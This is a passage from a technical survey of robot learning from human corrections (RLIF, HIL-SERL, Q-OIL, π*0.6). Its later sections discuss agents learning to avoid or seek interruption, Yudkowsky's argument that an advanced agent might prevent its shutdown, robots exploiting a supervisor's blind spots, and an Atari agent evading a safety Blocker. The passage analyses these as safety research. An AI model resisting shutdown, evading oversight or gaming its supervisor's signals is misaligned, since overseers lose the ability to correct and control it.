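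The quality of the correction doesn't affect the reward, so the policy can become better than its supervisor. In one test with a one-legged hopping robot, the simulated supervisor was much better at judging the robot's actions than at controlling the robot itself. On its own, the supervisor scored about 15 on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100. The policy trained with RLIF scored 108, and the one trained with HG-DAgger scored 25.

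Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real arm with a human supervisor. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters in every test attempt. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

They also proved a bound on how far the finished policy can fall short. Let V\* be the value of the best possible policy, V₁ the value of the policy that the supervisor uses as a standard when deciding whether to step in, and V₂ the value of the supervisor's own way of acting. The shortfall is at most

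- V\* − V₂ plus an error term for DAgger,
- V\* − (the larger of V₁ and V₂) plus a similar error term for RLIF.

A person who recognizes every bad push but levels the ring clumsily has a high V₁ and a low V₂, which gives RLIF the advantage. The theorem assumes that supervisors follow the action-suboptimality rule, but the eight-person study found that people don't, so it does not directly cover them. The peg and cloth results suggest that the method can still work with people, at least on short tasks with one attentive supervisor.

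### HIL-SERL: storing the correction as experience

The human-in-the-loop method that Teegavarapu and colleagues called HIL gives the takeover itself no reward or penalty. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed it under the name HIL-SERL. The reward is

r = 1 when the task is complete, and 0 on every other step,

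and a classifier trained on camera images decides whether the task is complete. The program keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects everything the robot does. Corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each batch of training data comes half from one store and half from the other, so corrections turn up more often than their number would suggest.

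The critic uses the same update as RLIF. From the recording it learns that lifting the ring at step 61 leads to success 39 steps later, which is worth 0.99³⁹, or 0.68. The jam still keeps a low value as long as the policy would go on pushing, because the target for the push at step 60 depends on a′, the action the policy would choose at step 61, rather than on the supervisor's action.

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the critic overestimate values early in training and can destabilize learning. They found that the policy improved faster when the supervisor made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

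HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all ten tasks where the researchers used live corrections, including installing computer parts and assembling a car dashboard. HG-DAgger averaged 54% on these tasks with the same number of training attempts and a similar number of interventions. The paper's average for imitation is 49.7% because it includes two more tasks, where the comparison was plain behavior cloning. Each figure is based on 100 test attempts. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, but fitting a belt onto pulleys took six.

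The policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. Discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas imitation tends to reproduce the supervisor's pace.

To see what the corrections contributed, the researchers removed them and provided 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The extra demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections on the two tasks that required precise contact. Success fell from 100% to 48% at inserting a memory card and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement that a person can hardly correct midway.

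### Q-OIL: a bonus that must not spread

A reward that comes only at the end can be slow to take effect. In the four-person comparison of learning methods, for example, HIL failed to learn in 8,000 or 12,000 steps of training per task, which is at most 10 minutes at 20 steps per second. Q-OIL speeds up learning by adding a bonus b to every step when the supervisor is in control, so that the policy tries similar actions.

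Adding such a bonus to an ordinary critic has a serious side effect. If b is 0.1, the 20 correcting steps earn 2 points in all, twice the reward for completing the task. The critic passes this value back to the earlier states, in which the arm was jamming the ring, so the agent learns that jamming the ring is good. Peng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they rewarded human actions.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. Let h be 1 if the supervisor is in control and 0 otherwise. Training moves

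- the task critic Q₁(s, a) toward r + γ × Q₁(s′, a′),
- the optimistic critic Q₂(s, a) toward r + b × h + γ × Q₁(s′, a′).

The optimistic critic takes its estimate of future reward from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. Lifting the ring at step 61 therefore earns the bonus, but the push at step 60 does not. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q₂. A smaller training term, weighted at about 0.1, also makes it more likely to choose the supervisor's recorded actions.

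The table shows this calculation for the choice at step 41, with γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1. The results for the methods with a task reward hold if the policy has already learned to rescue a jammed ring as the supervisor did.

| Training signal | Value of tilting the ring | Value of lowering it cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −0.83 | 0 |
| HIL-SERL | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Bonus with one critic | 2.04 | 0.83 |
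| Q-OIL's optimistic critic | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Only the bonus with a single critic gives the tilt a higher value than a clean descent. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this effect in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent had to walk to a goal and a program sometimes corrected it. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily toward the goal. In the simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

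The same leak may help explain why a reinforcement learning method did much worse than Sirius when Liu and colleagues trained it on Sirius's data. The method's reward was 1 for success, 0.25 for each correcting step and −0.25 for each step just before a takeover. In the ring example, the takeover would add 5 points and the 15 steps before it would subtract 3.75, so before discounting, jamming the ring and being rescued would earn 1.25, more than the success itself. Liu and colleagues instead say that values were hard to learn because the data contained only attempts that eventually succeeded.

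Teegavarapu and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the bonus fades by itself because interventions make up a shrinking share of the data as the policy improves. If the policy makes the same lifting movement nine times for every time the supervisor made it, the average bonus for that movement falls to a tenth of its original value. But a correction that the policy never adopts keeps its full bonus, however rare it becomes.

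### How strong Q-OIL's results are

The hardest tests used a two-armed robot and a large pretrained policy that had been given 25 demonstrations of each task. Q-OIL trained a smaller network to adjust this policy's movements. The comparison method, BC+RL, was the same but had no bonus.

| | Q-OIL | BC+RL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
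| Share of training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Share of training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The difference between the methods on the backpack task is far too large to be luck in the test attempts. The difference on the coffee task could be luck, since two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. The paper describes only one training run per method on the backpack task, with 17 takeovers for Q-OIL and 36 for BC+RL, so it is unknown how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Both methods improved the first half of each task, such as picking up the bottle, but they differed in the second half, where the robot had to stretch the pocket open or pour.

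On three further tasks with a single real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised the training on these tasks. Q-OIL also did best on both simulated tasks in the four-person comparison. The evidence for the bonus is consistent across quite different setups, but it comes from very few supervisors.

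### π∗0.6: corrections beside autonomous practice

The company Physical Intelligence used corrections on a larger scale to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method that keeps every step of an attempt, good or bad, and labels it by its advantage:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(state N steps later) − V(state now).

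The reward is −1 per step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure, so V is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose that V is −20 when the arm tilts the ring and −45 ten steps later, when the ring is stuck. The advantage is then −10 − 45 + 20 = −35. Steps whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the label "positive" and the others "negative". The supervisor's corrections always count as positive. Training minimizes the average of

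−log π(a|s) − α × log π(a|s, label),

where α sets the weight of the second term. The policy thus learns what good and bad actions look like, and when the robot works, the program feeds it the "positive" label.

The fixed label for corrections relies on experts correcting well. The value estimates can mislead for a different reason, which is that they come from how recorded attempts ended. If the supervisor always rescues a jammed ring, the jam looks like a 40-step delay rather than a failure. Attempts without a supervisor help offset this, because they show what a jam leads to when nobody steps in.

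For box assembly, each of two training rounds included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a supervisor could step in. If every supervised attempt had lasted 10 minutes, the time limit in the tests, the two rounds would have required 120 hours of supervision. The number of boxes completed per hour fell at first but had doubled by the end of the second round. The final policy folded and labeled about 90% of the boxes within the time limit.

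It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because the box experiment had no version without them. In two other tests, the robot improved substantially through autonomous practice alone. In the first, it folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts per round. Its success rate rose above 90% after one round, and its output per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. In the second, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

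Amin and colleagues say corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They don't expect corrections to improve details such as speed, because intervening disrupts the task and even experts do it inconsistently. This fits the HIL-SERL results, in which removing corrections severely hurt performance on a task the robot could not work out alone but did no harm on one it could. A supervisor's time is probably best spent correcting failures that the robot's own practice doesn't fix.

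### When a robot learns to avoid its supervisor

While all these methods try to learn more from a takeover, Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how an agent can avoid learning the wrong thing from one. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

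The robot has learned to avoid being interrupted. It could also learn to seek interruption if takeovers led to reward, as with the single critic in the ring example. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent both behaviors.

They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior. When someone presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as shutting down, instead of its own. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for the task without interruptions. Formally,

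V(best uninterrupted policy) − V(agent's own policy) → 0

as training goes on. Both values assume that no further interruption will happen. The warehouse robot should therefore keep going outside, as if nobody would ever stop it again.

Whether a learning method meets this definition depends on how it estimates the future. Two classic methods move Q(s, a) toward these targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in the next state)
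- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Without discounting or later rewards, Q-learning assigns going out a value of 1, because carrying a box is the best action available there. Forced shutdowns don't change that value. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually did, including the shutdowns, and assigns going out a value of 0.5. A robot trained with Sarsa therefore prefers sorting, which is worth 0.6.

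Sarsa needs only a small change to pass. After an interruption, its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. HIL-SERL's critic and Q-OIL's task critic use the same form of update, so they don't automatically assign a high value to a jam that ends in a rescue.

### What the proofs cover

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that learns from camera images with a neural network meets none of these conditions in practice. HIL-SERL, for example, uses the same kind of update as Q-learning, but its value estimates can still become inflated after long takeovers.

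The agent must also be able to explore despite the interruptions, so the proofs require it to ignore some of them. In one version, the chance that it obeys the button at step t is at most

1 − c / log t,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this but slows exploration. For an emergency stop, even a small chance of being ignored may be unacceptable, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance of obeying could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

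The result also depends on what the program records. If it records the shutdown as the robot's action, Q-learning can ignore the shutdown. If it records that the robot tried to carry a box and ended up inside with no reward, the shutdown is treated as part of the environment, and Q-learning also learns that going out often fails. A takeover system that stores the policy's intended action instead of the supervisor's would cause this error.

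Orseau and Armstrong extended the proof to an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent. They presented it as a counterexample to the concern that a highly capable agent would necessarily resist shutdown. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objected that work of this kind changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. An agent that pursues future outcomes might foresee the first interruption and act to prevent it. Such an agent would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

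The two positions are compatible. The idealized agent plans as if nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to resist interruption. Yudkowsky is concerned about agents that include the interruption in their plans. His concern is an argument about more advanced systems, not an experimental finding, and the proof neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Evidence about the task, or no trace at all

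RLIF trains the agent to avoid takeovers, while safe interruptibility requires that the agent not learn to avoid them, because the two start from different assumptions about the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the task correctly, so an interruption adds no information and can only distort what the agent learns. In RLIF, the takeovers are the only reward signal the agent can learn from.

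Real tasks usually fall between these cases. If rain damages the robot, the shutdown is evidence of a harm that the designers left out of the warehouse reward. If the person stops the robot because the building is closing, the shutdown is not evidence about whether going outside is a good idea. Likewise, in the ring task, a takeover should affect the value of tilting the ring if the person took over because the ring jammed, but not if they did so because someone else needed the table.

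The program can't always tell from the recording which of these reasons applied. Supervisors could mark a takeover as unrelated to the robot's performance, just as they rated their own delays for LfDI, and the program would then leave out the penalty. None of the studies described here tested this.

Preventing interruptions from affecting what an agent learns also creates more work for the supervisor. A safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, even though a person has to fetch it on half of its trips, because its reward doesn't account for that person's time. A penalty for takeovers accounts for that time, but only crudely.

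### Mistakes that the supervisor doesn't see

A penalty for takeovers discourages only the mistakes that the supervisor notices. Suppose the arm can approach the cylinder from two sides. From the front, it jams the ring in 10% of attempts, and the supervisor always sees this and steps in. From behind, it scrapes the ring in 30% of attempts, but the camera view is poor and the supervisor notices only a quarter of the scrapes. The front approach leads to 0.1 takeovers per attempt and the rear approach to 0.075. RLIF's reward therefore favors the rear approach, even though it causes three times as many mistakes.

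RLIF's theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the chance of a takeover depends on how bad the action is, not on whether anyone can see it. Luo, Dong and colleagues found in simulation that policies got worse as the supervisor's judgment became less accurate, which supports part of the concern. It remains a conjecture that a robot would also learn to exploit a supervisor's blind spots. The closest example is the Atari agent that found a place where the Blocker failed to recognize danger, but the Blocker was a trained network, and the agent had a separate reward for getting around it.

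RLIF also gives no reward for finishing the task. An arm that holds the ring motionless above the cylinder gets a perfect score unless the supervisor steps in, so a supervisor who intervened only to prevent damage would teach the robot to stand still. People also tend to step in when progress stops, which probably helps explain why the method worked on the real arm.

A separate reward for success, like the one in HIL-SERL, removes the advantage of standing still and penalizes hidden mistakes that cause the attempt to fail. It doesn't penalize scraping a ring that still ends up on the cylinder, because the classifier marks the task complete. The supervisor also sees no reason to step in, so neither signal records the damage.
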